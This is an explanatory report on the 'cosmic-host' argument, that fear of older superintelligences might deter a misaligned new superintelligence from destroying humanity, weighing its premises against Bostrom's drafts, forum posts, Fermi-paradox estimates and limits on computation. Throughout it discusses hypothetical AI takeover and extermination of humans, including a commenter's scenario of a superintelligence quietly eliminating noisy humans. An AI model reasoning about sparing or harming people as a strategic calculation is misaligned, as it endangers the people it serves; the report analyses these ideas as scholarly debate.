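# Would a new superintelligence be constrained by older ones elsewhere? The cosmic-host argument and its assumptions

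## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

The cosmic-host argument is a proposed reason why a very powerful artificial mind might leave humanity alone even if nobody managed to give it good goals. The universe is old and large, so other artificial minds may already exist, and some may be far stronger than anything humans could build. Those older minds might object to a new one that destroys the species that made it, and might punish it. A new mind that could foresee this would hold back. Pieces of the argument appear in a short story, two drafts by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and a handful of internet forum posts, and it has had very little formal treatment.

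A superintelligence is a mind, artificial or otherwise, that far exceeds humans in practically every kind of thinking. In this report, "the newcomer" is the newly created superintelligence whose conduct is in question, and an "elder" is any superintelligence that existed before it. The newcomer is misaligned if its goals differ from those its makers intended or would endorse.

Misalignment need not involve malice towards humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, hold that the most likely result of a rush to build smarter-than-human AI is a system that consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some goal and wipes out humanity in the process. A forum post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds another motive, which is that people who have just built one superintelligence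 could build a second that might be a real rival to the first. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* rejects the view that a takeover by misaligned AIs is overwhelmingly likely to kill everyone.

The cosmic-host argument leaves the newcomer's goals and motives as they are but adds a deterrent, the fear of older superintelligences. How strong that fear must be depends on the motive. One planet's resources matter little to a mind that could spread through a galaxy, so a slight fear might be enough if the newcomer wanted only resources. A possible rival threatens everything the newcomer wants, so the fear would have to be correspondingly greater, unless the newcomer could keep humans alive and stop them from building anything.

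### The six premises

Stated in full, the argument needs all of the following:

1. Elders exist.
2. Some elders can reach the newcomer, or something it values, soon enough to matter to it.
3. Those elders are stronger than the newcomer, by enough to inflict a serious loss on it.
4. They can learn what the newcomer does.
5. They would punish it for harming its makers (its progenitors), and would treat it better if it did them no harm.
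6. The newcomer believes enough of this to change its conduct.

The conclusion is that the newcomer spares humanity whatever its goals happen to be.

The argument needs all of its first five premises to hold, so its probability can be low even if each premise is fairly likely. If a new superintelligence gave each premise a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would put the chance that all five are true at about 3 per cent. At 90 per cent each, the chance would be 59 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has good estimates for any of the premises. Whether a 3 per cent chance would be enough to influence the superintelligence's behaviour depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

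Premise 6 is different because it concerns what the newcomer believes. The forum post *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) argues that the newcomer might behave well even if alien civilisations don't exist or can't be reached from Earth, so long as it is uncertain enough about them. This makes the argument easier to defend, but the protection for humans is less reassuring because it depends on the newcomer's ignorance. A superintelligence with good telescopes and plenty of time could probably learn enough to reduce that uncertainty.

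The argument's importance for humans depends on premise 5. An elder might object to many things that a young superintelligence could do, such as expanding quickly, building weapons or using up energy that the elder wants for itself. The threat of punishment for these would give the newcomer a reason to stay at home, but not to share that home with the people who already live there.

### Deterrence and annihilation

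This literature tends to mix two ideas about dangerous elders. In the deterrence version, a newcomer avoids certain conduct because elders would punish it. In the annihilation version, elders would destroy a newcomer whatever it does.

Only the deterrence version gives the newcomer a reason to behave well, because a threat can influence behavior only if carrying it out depends on that behavior. Let *p* be the probability that elders destroy the newcomer if it harms humans, *q* the probability that they destroy it if it spares them, and *L* the loss it would suffer. The incentive to spare humans is then (*p* − *q*) × *L*. If the newcomer expects destruction with probability 0.9 either way, the incentive is zero, however large *L* is.

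The annihilation version draws mainly on the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin. According to this hypothesis, the universe seems silent because civilisations hide, each afraid that a more advanced one will find and destroy it. The economist Wim Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, uses the hypothesis as one of two arguments that an alien artificial intelligence would pose an existential risk to humanity. He also thinks that any advanced alien civilisation humans encounter is likely to be such an intelligence. If he is right about elders of this sort, a newcomer on Earth has strong reason to fear them, but that doesn't give it any reason to be kind.

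A newcomer that fears discovery may even have a reason to treat humans worse, because humans are noisy. A reader who commented on one of the forum posts pointed to wars and to the ordinary electromagnetic signals that already leak from Earth. The same reader expected a frightened superintelligence to disable or eliminate hostile humans if it could do so without making extraordinary noise of its own. Dark forest elders would thus penalise an act for being conspicuous, so a discreet extermination might go unpunished.

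A related argument tries to show that even purely hostile aliens could give a superintelligence reason to treat humans well. *Game theory effect of potential alien civilizations on AI* proposes that a superintelligence facing such a threat would want humans as allies, because minds with a different evolutionary history might supply strategies that a purely artificial civilisation would lack. Humans would survive because they are useful, and no older superintelligence would have to care about them. The argument therefore depends on biological thinking having military value, a claim that looks weak if the new superintelligence already surpasses humans in practically every kind of thought. The paper concedes that the argument does not apply to an AI that lacks any concept of self-preservation trade-offs and pursues something arbitrary, such as making paper clips.

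### A story about an older brother

The earliest text in this line of argument is Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*. He wrote it about five years before reposting it on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017, with the reasoning unchanged. The main character is 9-tsiak, an artificial mind that wakes near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago. A biological society built 9-tsiak in the hope of bringing new life to a dying planet, and 9-tsiak's goal is to maximise a quantity called A.

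Within milliseconds, 9-tsiak begins to assess threats. The universe is billions of years old, so 9-tsiak reasons that it is very unlikely to be the first superintelligence. One even a few days older would have an unbeatable lead in resources and processing power, and would regard 9-tsiak as a nuisance. 9-tsiak therefore puts the probability of its own destruction at roughly 1.

Up to this point, the story fits the annihilation version. Alexander then makes the threat conditional by having 9-tsiak simulate the elder it fears and strike a bargain with the simulation, without exchanging any signal with the elder itself. The elder was once in the same position and was just as frightened. As part of the bargain, 9-tsiak will spare the planets and biological precursors of any potential superintelligence.

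This clause is an earlier version of premise 5, but it protects a different group of people. The elder in the story wants its own makers left alone so that it can come into existence, and it threatens any superintelligence that has not promised to leave them alone. The clause therefore protects civilisations that have yet to build their superintelligence. The elder's stated reason doesn't cover a newcomer's own makers, who have already built theirs, except in so far as they might build another. The closing scene, set on Earth in 2114, shows humans living pleasantly under the care of a superintelligence called the Demiurge, but Alexander never attributes its kindness to fear of an elder. The Demiurge does take credit for the answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of alien civilisations in so large and old a universe. On this account, nobody came because the superintelligences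 had agreed to stay away and conceal their works.

### What Bostrom claims

The argument's vocabulary comes from Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft on the nature of morality. Bostrom conjectures that norms are nested in the same way as communities. A family has its own norms, the society around it has others, and so on up to the highest level, where a "cosmic host" might set norms. He gives two reasons why such distant norms could matter to a person. First, higher-level entities may be able to affect that person, or things the person cares about, and may care how the person acts. Second, even without such direct power, they could matter indirectly, just as a worker who answers only to a junior manager does well to keep track of what the senior manager wants. Premises 2 and 5 both appear here in early form, though Bostrom hedges them with "may" and addresses them to human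 beings.

Bostrom (2024) returned to the idea two years later in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*. He defines the cosmic host as the entity or set of entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale". That scale is the cosmos, which for him includes the multiverse and anything else that exists. The host could include galactic civilisations, superintelligences, gods or the operators of a computer simulation. Cosmic norms are the rules of conduct that its members might share or uphold.

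The cosmic host is a much broader class than the elders. It includes beings in other universes, who could never travel to Earth, and even superintelligences that humans have yet to create. Bostrom concludes that a cosmic host probably exists, but this does not support the first two premises of the deterrence argument. By his definition, a host can exist even if no member is both older than the newcomer and able to reach it. He also says that some regions of space and time may be physically inaccessible to every member.

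His main thesis is that humans have moral and prudential reason to create a superintelligence that becomes a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms as its powers grow. The prudential reason is that what happens to humans or their interests might depend, directly or indirectly, on whether they conform to those norms. He discusses the moral reasons at greater length. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality consists in, humans might owe them some deference, as a guest does to the rules of a house, or the host might know more about moral truth than a young species does. He compares creating such a superintelligence to raising a child to be a good citizen.

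He comes closest to deterrence in Appendix A3, where he writes that superintelligences would presumably recognise the reasons for respecting cosmic norms. He says we may expect them to comply so far as those reasons are prudential, but that compliance with moral reasons may depend on whether a superintelligence has moral motives of its own.

Bostrom does not build a deterrence argument from that remark, though one could start there. He never argues that elders watch newcomers and punish offenders, that killing one's makers would count as an offence, or that a misaligned superintelligence would spare humanity out of caution. He is openly unsure which newcomers a host would welcome. He notes that if alignment failures generally led to AIs with the same goal, a host made up mostly of such AIs may well prefer that the next one be misaligned too. Anyone who cites him for the claim that elders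 will keep a bad superintelligence in check attributes to him two or three premises that he left open.

A March 2026 forum post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, reconstructs the assumptions in Bostrom's draft as a series in which each depends on the ones before it. They are that some version of rationality is a useful way to think about such minds; that at least some civilisations can coordinate at scale; that they have stable preferences about the cosmos at large; that some of those preferences bind others, morally or prudentially; and that a superintelligence can discover them. The series does not include detection or punishment as separate assumptions.

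The same post distinguishes a norm, which persists because many parties expect one another to comply, from domination, where a rule holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort. By that distinction, the deterrence version hardly needs cosmic norms, since one powerful elder that strongly disliked newcomers that kill their makers would be enough. Norms that nobody enforces, however admirable, would not restrain a newcomer without moral motives.

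### The forum posts

The most compact statement of the deterrence idea is a short LessWrong post, *ASI Game Theory: The Cosmic Dark Forest Deterrent*. Its steps run as follows:

1. If superintelligences tend towards hostility, the one that humans build would probably not be the first in the cosmos.
2. More advanced superintelligences would have evolutionary or technological advantages over newer ones.
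3. Any hostile superintelligence therefore faces a high probability that a more advanced one will detect and eliminate it.
4. Add the dark forest hypothesis, and hostility carries an "infinite risk for minimal gain": the resources to be won are finite, while destruction is a potentially infinite loss.
5. This creates strong pressure in favour of superintelligences that cooperate or do not expand, even if the probability that more advanced ones exist is only modest.
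6. The absence of visible aliens could support the theory, since either elders neutralised the hostile superintelligences or the benevolent ones have no interest in conspicuous engineering.

The post then addresses any future superintelligence that may read it and recommends cooperation.

Several of these steps do not follow. In step 1, we cannot infer from hostility how many superintelligences there are or in what order they arose; that inference would have to rest on the age and size of the universe. Step 3 infers from the elders' strength that they could detect a newcomer, without explaining how. The silence in step 6 is poor evidence for enforcement, because it fits equally well with elders who are pacifists and keep to themselves.

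Step 4 has a deeper problem. In a dark forest, civilisations destroy whatever they find, so a cooperative newcomer is as much a target as a hostile one. The post takes its threat from the annihilation version but its moral from the deterrence version. To join them, it would have to show that elders can tell a peaceful newcomer from a dangerous one and would let the peaceful one live. The post also changes the offence. Its elders punish hostile expansion, but a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth without expanding at all.

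*Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* is more careful and much more detailed. It correctly identifies the offence as destroying one's makers, and describes the penalty as retaliation or exclusion. Other superintelligences might take the offender for a ruthless maximiser and shut it out of coalitions and agreements to share resources. Keeping humans alive would hedge against that and take comparatively few resources. The post also lists objections, including that humans might matter as little in bargaining between superintelligences as honey bees have in bargaining between humans. It does not present the survival of humans as likely, and offers a "conditional and temporary reprieve" at best.

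In this version, however, the civilisations judging a newcomer need not be older than it. The post starts from a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which humanity may have appeared early in cosmic history, with other fast-expanding civilisations likely to arise later. A newcomer that expects to meet younger neighbours in a few hundred million years has some reason to care about its reputation. It has less reason to fear overwhelming punishment, because premise 3 no longer follows from age and the neighbours may only be its equals.

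Another post, *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet*, proposes creating the punishers deliberately. Civilisations that succeed in aligning their superintelligences would have them commit in advance to punishing unaligned ones. The larger the share of the future these enforcers seem likely to control, the more an unaligned superintelligence should be willing to set aside for its makers in the hope of avoiding punishment. The enforcers would come from civilisations that want makers to survive, which gives them a reason to punish that premise 5 otherwise leaves out. The proposal also requires at least one civilisation to solve the alignment problem.

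## Are there likely to be older superintelligences within reach?

The first two premises of the cosmic-host argument are that elders exist and that some of them can reach the newcomer soon enough to matter to it. The first premise is much easier to support than the two together. A larger universe is more likely to contain elders somewhere, but almost all of the added space is too far away for anyone in it to affect Earth.

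### Which members of a cosmic host could act on Earth?

Bostrom's confidence that a cosmic host exists comes partly from the number of ways one could exist. Only some of these would produce an older superintelligence that could physically interfere with a new one on Earth.

| Route to a host | Would it supply elders? | Could they physically act on Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| A very large or infinite universe | Almost certainly, somewhere | Only if they are close enough |
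| Other universes, from cosmic inflation or string theory | Probably, if those universes exist | No |
| Other branches, from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics | Probably, if the theory is true | No |
| Supernatural beings | Yes, if they exist | Yes |
| Simulators who run our world as a computation | Yes, if they exist | Yes, unless something restrains them |
| Superintelligences that humans build in future | No, because none would be older than the newcomer | Yes |

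The main astronomical reason to expect older superintelligences is the size of the universe. If space is flat or open, much the same everywhere, and simply connected (roughly, it does not loop back on itself), then it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Even a finite universe might be large enough to hold many. Bostrom is much less confident about the observable part. He says it is large enough that it might contain alien civilisations, but that this is very far from certain and "arguably not even likely".

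Bostrom has a particular doubt about one of the multiverse routes, the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Branches containing other civilisations might have so little weight that the theory doesn't change the expected amount of cosmic host. The weighting hardly matters for deterrence, because an older superintelligence in another branch can't send anything into ours.

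Simulators and gods could easily reach Earth. The case for simulators rests on different reasoning, which a later section examines. A god would be an elder with unlimited reach, but a newcomer would need religious rather than astronomical grounds to believe in one. The rest of the case for physical punishment therefore depends on elders in our own universe that are close enough to travel here.

### The limits of travel

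Nothing travels faster than light, and space is expanding, so distant galaxies recede while a traveller is on the way to them. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, gives the distance that a traveller or a wave of probes can cover as

χ = ∫ *u* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where the integral runs from departure to arrival. Here *u* is the speed relative to nearby galaxies and *a*(*t*) is the scale factor, the size of the universe at time *t* relative to its size today. The distance χ is a comoving distance, which means that it is measured on a grid that stretches with space, so that galaxies keep roughly fixed positions. As *a* grows, the same speed covers less of the grid each year. Travellers who left early therefore got disproportionately far.

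The universe's expansion is now approaching exponential growth, so a traveller leaving today can reach only galaxies now within a certain distance, however long it travels. With standard cosmological values, that limit is about 16 billion light years for a probe at almost the speed of light, and 1.6 billion at a tenth of that speed. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years in every direction, so even the fastest probe leaving today could reach only about 4 per cent of its volume. An elder that set out several billion years ago has a longer but still finite range.

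### How likely is it that anyone else exists?

The Fermi paradox gets much of its force from the Drake equation, which estimates the number *N* of detectable civilisations in our galaxy. It multiplies seven factors:

- the rate at which stars form
- the fraction of stars with planets
- the number of habitable planets in each such system
- the fraction of those on which life begins
- the fraction of those on which intelligence develops
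- the fraction of intelligent civilisations that are detectable
- the average time for which they stay detectable

People usually put a single best guess into each place and get a large number, which makes the empty sky look puzzling.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from treating uncertain estimates as exact. In their toy example, the chance that a star produces a civilisation is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Drawing the factors at random from their ranges instead produces an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The average is still about 100 civilisations,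 but a few low draws together are enough to leave the galaxy empty.

They applied this to the real equation in two ways. First, they randomly recombined published estimates, which gave a 30 per cent chance that *N* is below 1 and a 10 per cent chance that humans are alone in the observable universe. Second, they set their own ranges, such as two orders of magnitude for the rate of star formation and 100 years to 10 billion for the lifetime of a detectable civilisation. The origin of life had by far the widest range. They centred it on one occurrence per habitable planet, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the chemistry is.

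The second method gave a mean of 27 million civilisations per galaxy but a median of only 0.32. They then updated on various ways of interpreting the failure to find anyone:

| Evidence taken into account | Chance humans are alone in the galaxy | Chance humans are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisation around 1,000 sampled stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
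| No galaxy with a civilisation using most of its starlight | 66% | 54% |
| No interstellar settlement has reached us | 99.6% | 85% |

The last row matters most for deterrence, because an elder that could punish a distant newcomer would have to be able to cross interstellar space, and so would have had plenty of time to settle the galaxy. If we accept that row, there is only a 15 per cent chance of any other civilisation in the observable universe, and most of that universe is out of range. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any others are probably extremely far away and quite possibly "forever unreachable". They also say that settlement is hard to fit into the Drake equation, which assumes a steady state, and that the updates weaken if astronomers are systematically unable to recognise aliens. The more likely that is, the closer the answers come to the first row.

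These figures are only a proxy for the chance of older superintelligences, since they count detectable civilisations and a superintelligence might outlive its makers without being detectable. They also depend heavily on the range of probabilities assumed for the origin of life. Even with every other factor set to the most optimistic value in the literature, the chance of being alone in the observable universe was still 32 per cent. But the range reflects ignorance, so a single discovery could narrow it. If biologists found life on Mars that began independently of life on Earth, most of the pessimistic tail would disappear and premise 1 would look much stronger.

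### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reaches a different conclusion by starting from when humans appeared. It assumes that life must pass through several "hard steps" to reach our level, each normally taking far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing *n* such steps within a time *T* is then proportional to *T*ⁿ. The chance of developing cancer by a given age follows the same law, because cancer typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

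Under the power law, advanced life is far more likely to appear on planets that stay habitable for longer. Some small stars last about 2,000 times as long as the Sun, so most advanced life should appear in the distant future. The paper calculates that more than 99 per cent of it should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Humans therefore seem to have appeared surprisingly early.

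The proposed explanation is that civilisations like ours can appear only before a deadline. Some civilisations, which the paper calls "grabby", expand quickly, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent others like us from arising there. Once they have filled the universe, no empty space is left for new civilisations to arise in, so anyone who sees an empty sky must have appeared before then.

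The model has three parameters. Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth, with 6 as the middle estimate and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilisations arise by treating today as a typical date for one to begin, and the speed at which these civilisations expand from the fact that we can't see any. Grabby civilisations should occupy a third to a half of the universe by now, and a slow-moving one would look larger than the full Moon. But if they expand at close to the speed of light, their light arrives only shortly before they do, so they already occupy most places from which they would be visible. Hanson and colleagues therefore infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

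On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. The predicted waits vary widely within any one scenario. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half fall between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years, and only 1 per cent are shorter than 19 million years.

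This supports premise 1 better than the previous study does, but premise 2 remains doubtful. The estimated wait assumes that the newcomer also expands and meets its neighbour partway. If it stays at home, the neighbour takes about twice as long to arrive, measured in the model's time coordinate, which adjusts for cosmic expansion. A newcomer whose plans take a million years could finish them undisturbed. Only one that wants to hold galaxies for billions of years has much to lose, and it would have most of the wait to prepare.

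The first neighbour might not be older than the new superintelligence. In both scenarios for which the paper tabulates detailed figures, most grabby civilisations begin after today. The oldest tend to have the most territory but are not necessarily the nearest.

The model relies on the hard-steps account of evolution. Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues (2025) forcefully challenged that account, and without hard steps humans look much less early. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, also offers a rival explanation, that small stars don't produce observers like us. This would explain both why we live early and why we orbit a star like the Sun when about three quarters of stars are small red dwarfs. He compared it with a simple model in which all observers stop appearing after a certain date, whether because of grabby aliens or some other universal catastrophe. The small-star explanation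 fitted the two facts about 70 times better, because a cut-off date doesn't explain why we orbit the kind of star we do.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the grabby model, because Kipping's cut-off leaves out the power law that makes humans look so early. Hanson and colleagues also anticipated the small-star explanation, objecting that it assumes advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Such life might instead arise on ocean worlds, for instance, where most of the supposed problems with small stars hardly matter. The dispute remains open, but the case for elders in this model depends on the claim that our earliness needs a deadline to explain it.

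### Already here, or not here yet

Kipping's 2026 paper leaves out the hard steps. In his model, each galaxy has a small chance per billion years of launching a self-spreading wave of machines, and any galaxy the wave reaches stops producing observers like us. The only other inputs are the wave's speed and the date when launches could begin.

Even very rare launches could fill much of the universe. Suppose launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Half of the universe would be full today if one galaxy in a million had launched. At close to the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. In Kipping's formula, a tenfold rise in the launch rate then takes the full portion from 50 to 99.9 per cent. Only a narrow range of launch rates would leave the universe partly full, so expanding older superintelligences are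 either extraordinarily rare or nearly everywhere.

If an expanding older superintelligence has yet to reach our neighbourhood, any punishment from it is probably hundreds of millions of years away. If it is already here, premise 2 holds easily, but we need to explain why it left the Solar System looking untouched.

If an older superintelligence is within reach, we may not see it because it keeps quiet. Magnus Vinding calls beings that control our region without showing themselves "silent cosmic rulers". The zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, is an older version of this idea, in which aliens deliberately leave us alone, like animals in a reserve. A common objection is that a zoo needs every civilisation in the galaxy to obey the same rule. Kipping cites work by Duncan Forgan (2017), who found such a galaxy-wide culture contrived, given the distances and the speed of light.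 This is a strong objection to a zoo run by many independent species, but a weaker one to a single superintelligence that arrived first and copied one policy into every probe, although the copies would have to keep to that policy for a very long time.

An older superintelligence might be quiet without trying to hide. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) points out that failed searches for galaxy-scale energy use count against loud civilisations but do not rule out machines that spread inconspicuously. The grabby model excludes such quiet superintelligences by definition, so it provides no evidence against them. Astronomers might still find traces of them, a possibility covered in the later section on detection.

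Expansion may also leave gaps. In simulations dating back to Geoffrey Landis's 1998 work, colonies spread unevenly and bypass large pockets, so older superintelligences could be quite close to the Solar System without ever having entered it. Kipping thinks such gaps are less likely with machines, which have less need for pleasant planets than living settlers do.

An older superintelligence might also stay at home. If some fixed share of quiet civilisations turn grabby, the grabby model limits how many quiet ones we should expect nearby. For us to expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy, more than 10,000 would have to stay quiet for each one that expands. For us to expect one to be active there now, the ratio would have to be above 10 million to one, assuming that each lasts a million years. The lower ratio would be enough if the civilisation produced a superintelligence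 that never died, but it would still require many civilisations to stay small, whether by choice or because they were forced to.

Premise 2 can still hold, then, if older superintelligences are here but silent. But the Solar System would look untouched whether or not they were here, so a new superintelligence would have little reason to believe in them from observation alone. It would have to rely on a prior view about how common civilisations are.

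### Does our own existence count as evidence?

Some philosophers think anthropic reasoning, which treats our existence as evidence about the universe, can supply such a prior view. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should favour hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Other things being equal, a universe with a thousand times as many civilisations gets a thousand times the weight. Bostrom lists SIA among the considerations that could raise the probability of a cosmic host, but notes that other theories of anthropics conflict with it.

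SIA favours universes with more observers, but expanding civilisations prevent other observers from arising, so the most crowded universe isn't necessarily the most favoured. Kipping assumes that civilisations like ours arise in proportion to the launch rate, so a higher rate creates more observers until the expanding waves leave too little room for them. The number of observers peaks when about 63 per cent of the universe is full. If that is right, our existence favours a universe with many expanding elders, although none that has reached us. Kipping adds that SIA without this expansion would predict a crowded sky, which we don't see, so people who accept SIA need something that suppresses observers. Expanding machines would suppress them, but other things might too.

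Under the main rival, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as though we were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. This gives almost no help here, because even in an infinite universe that was 99.9 per cent full, observers like us would still arise in the remaining gaps and see empty surroundings, as we do.

The best-known objection to SIA is that it makes people too confident about questions they haven't tested. Suppose two theories of the universe fit all the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. SIA makes that theory a trillion times more likely, so a philosopher who accepted SIA could tell physicists that they needn't run the experiment that would decide between the two. Defenders accept this consequence or argue that it is less strange than it looks, and there is no settled theory of anthropics. Two new superintelligences with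 the same astronomical evidence could therefore reach very different estimates of how many older ones exist.

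## Would an older superintelligence be stronger?

Premise 3 of the cosmic-host argument is that the older superintelligences within reach are strong enough to inflict a serious loss on a new one. Writers usually infer this from age. In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, 9-tsiak assumes that a lead of even a few days cannot be overcome, without considering how far away the older mind might be. An older superintelligence is probably stronger, but how much stronger depends on how ability grows and whether that growth ever stops.

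### What a few days are worth

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines a formula that researchers often use for AI systems that build better AI systems:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

Here *A* is ability, *t* is time, and *k* and *r* are constants. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the older mind always stays ahead by the same proportion. A mind whose ability doubles every month would always be about 7 per cent more capable than a rival three days behind it. If *r* is above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote, a date at which the formula gives infinite ability, and small leads become enormous just before it. With *r* = 2, a mind with the same three-day lead would be 4 times as capable as its rival one day before reaching its asymptote, and 73 times as capable one hour before.

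Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real system to reach the asymptote. Something would probably stop the growth earlier, perhaps an upper limit on ability, so the steep curve would be the start of an S-shaped one. He also argues that this kind of growth is harder to achieve than recent models imply, because the time each system takes to build its successor would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

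A few days' lead could therefore matter a great deal between two AI projects on the same planet, but hardly at all between stars. The nearest star to the Sun is more than four light years away, so a probe travelling at half the speed of light would need over eight years to get here, and the newcomer's burst of growth might be finished by then. Jules, a reader who commented on *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, similarly argued that once a superintelligence has found the easy improvements and taken over its surroundings, it can't grow much faster than it absorbs new solar systems. Its position relative to resources and competitors should then matter far more than its age.

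### Two meanings of "bounded"

People who say a superintelligence would be "bounded" may mean that a new one would be more limited than older ones. They may also mean that all intelligence has a capability ceiling, set by physics or the nature of problems, beyond which more age or thought adds no ability.

Deterrence requires a newcomer to be weaker than older superintelligences, but a ceiling on capability gives it a chance to catch up, because the older ones may have stopped improving long ago. So even if no mind is unlimited, it doesn't follow that the newcomer should fear stronger ones.

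Some problems clearly have a ceiling. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which has a perfect strategy that no amount of intelligence can beat. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that search is far too large to carry out, so players can get closer to perfection without reaching it. The same paper uses a measure of intelligence, running from zero to one, that averages how well a mind would do across all possible environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Intelligence in this sense has an upper bound, and minds at the bound could differ only in speed and available information.

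It is much less clear whether this applies to war, engineering or politics between superintelligences, because the real world is far richer than chess. The paper allows that the world's richness may be unlimited.

Intelligence could also have a ceiling because the gains from self-improvement shrink. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system that improves itself forever, with each gain half the size of the last, but never exceeds twice its original intelligence. After ten rounds it would have made 99.9 per cent of the improvement it could ever make, so an older system that had been through a million rounds would be practically no better than a newer one that had been through ten.

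*The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as in the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + .... It also suggests that any limits may be too far off to matter in practice. The first point is correct, but growth of this kind would give an older superintelligence little lasting advantage. If a mind gained ability each year according to that series, it would have 7.5 units after 1,000 years and 14.4 after a million. If a thousand-year-old mind and a million-year-old mind both continued for another million years, the younger would have 14.4 units and the older 15.1. The older mind would always be ahead, but its lead would become too small to matter much.

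### What physics allows

The best evidence for a ceiling comes from the physics of computation. A computer has to move from one physical state to another in order to do anything, and quantum mechanics limits how fast it can do so with a given amount of energy. According to Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, a machine with average energy *E* can perform at most

2*E* / π*ħ*

operations per second, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant. If we could use all the energy locked up in a kilogram of matter, the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor gets less energy and runs more slowly. Memory has a limit too, set by the number of distinct states that a system can take.

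Energy also limits computation. Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, proportional to temperature. At the present temperature of empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the Sun's entire output could power roughly 10⁴⁹ erasures a second, fewer than the operations per second that Lloyd's formula allows for one kilogram. A superintelligence could avoid much of this energy use by computing reversibly, so that it seldom erases anything. It would probably still run short of power long before it reached Lloyd's limit, which Lloyd does not guarantee anyone will reach.

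A computer in a place where time runs faster could finish a long calculation while its owner waited only briefly. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that physical effects consistently prevent this method from making impossible computations possible. They find that the speed-up can grow at most exponentially with time, at a rate set by the energies that the computer and its owner can withstand. This rules out an infinite speed-up in a finite time, but is a much looser limit than a fixed maximum speed.

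These limits apply equally to old and young minds in our universe. They limit computing per unit of energy, not total computing, so an elder with a thousand stars could still do a thousand times as much computing as a newcomer with one. But it could not always use all that power on a single problem. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) notes that even a computer built around one star could suffer from communication delays, because its parts are so far apart. A mind spread over thousands of light years would have to work more like a loose federation.

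Bostrom discusses how a new superintelligence that eventually becomes "technologically mature" should treat the cosmic host. He doesn't define the phrase there, but in his earlier work it means roughly that a civilisation has acquired most of the capabilities that physical law permits. He presumes that members of the host have superintelligent AI, efficient space travel, probes that copy themselves, and the ability to run vast numbers of simulations of histories like ours. A newcomer might acquire all of these quite early. If civilisations that reach technological maturity remain there, one that reached it a billion years ago has no better technology than one that has just reached it.

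Bostrom mentions, as an exception, that some members of the host may live under different physical laws and be able to do things that are impossible here. This could apply to simulators, but older superintelligences in our own universe would have the same physical limits as a new one.

### Equal skill, unequal territory

If there is a ceiling and the newcomer reaches it within a few centuries, the elder has no advantage in skill, but it may have vastly more territory. A simple model shows how much this could matter.

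Two superintelligences begin 600,000 light years apart in uniform space, and each expands in all directions at half the speed of light. The elder is one million years older than the newcomer. We start when the newcomer is 1,000 years old.

| Time | Elder's radius (light years) | Newcomer's radius (light years) | Ratio of volumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,500 | 500 | About 1 billion to 1 |
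| 99,000 years later, when the frontiers meet | 550,000 | 50,000 | 1,331 to 1 |

The two frontiers start 99,000 light years apart and approach each other at a combined rate of one light year per year. Before they meet, the elder's radius grows by a tenth while the newcomer's grows a hundredfold, so the elder no longer has its billion-to-one advantage by the time it is close enough to use it.

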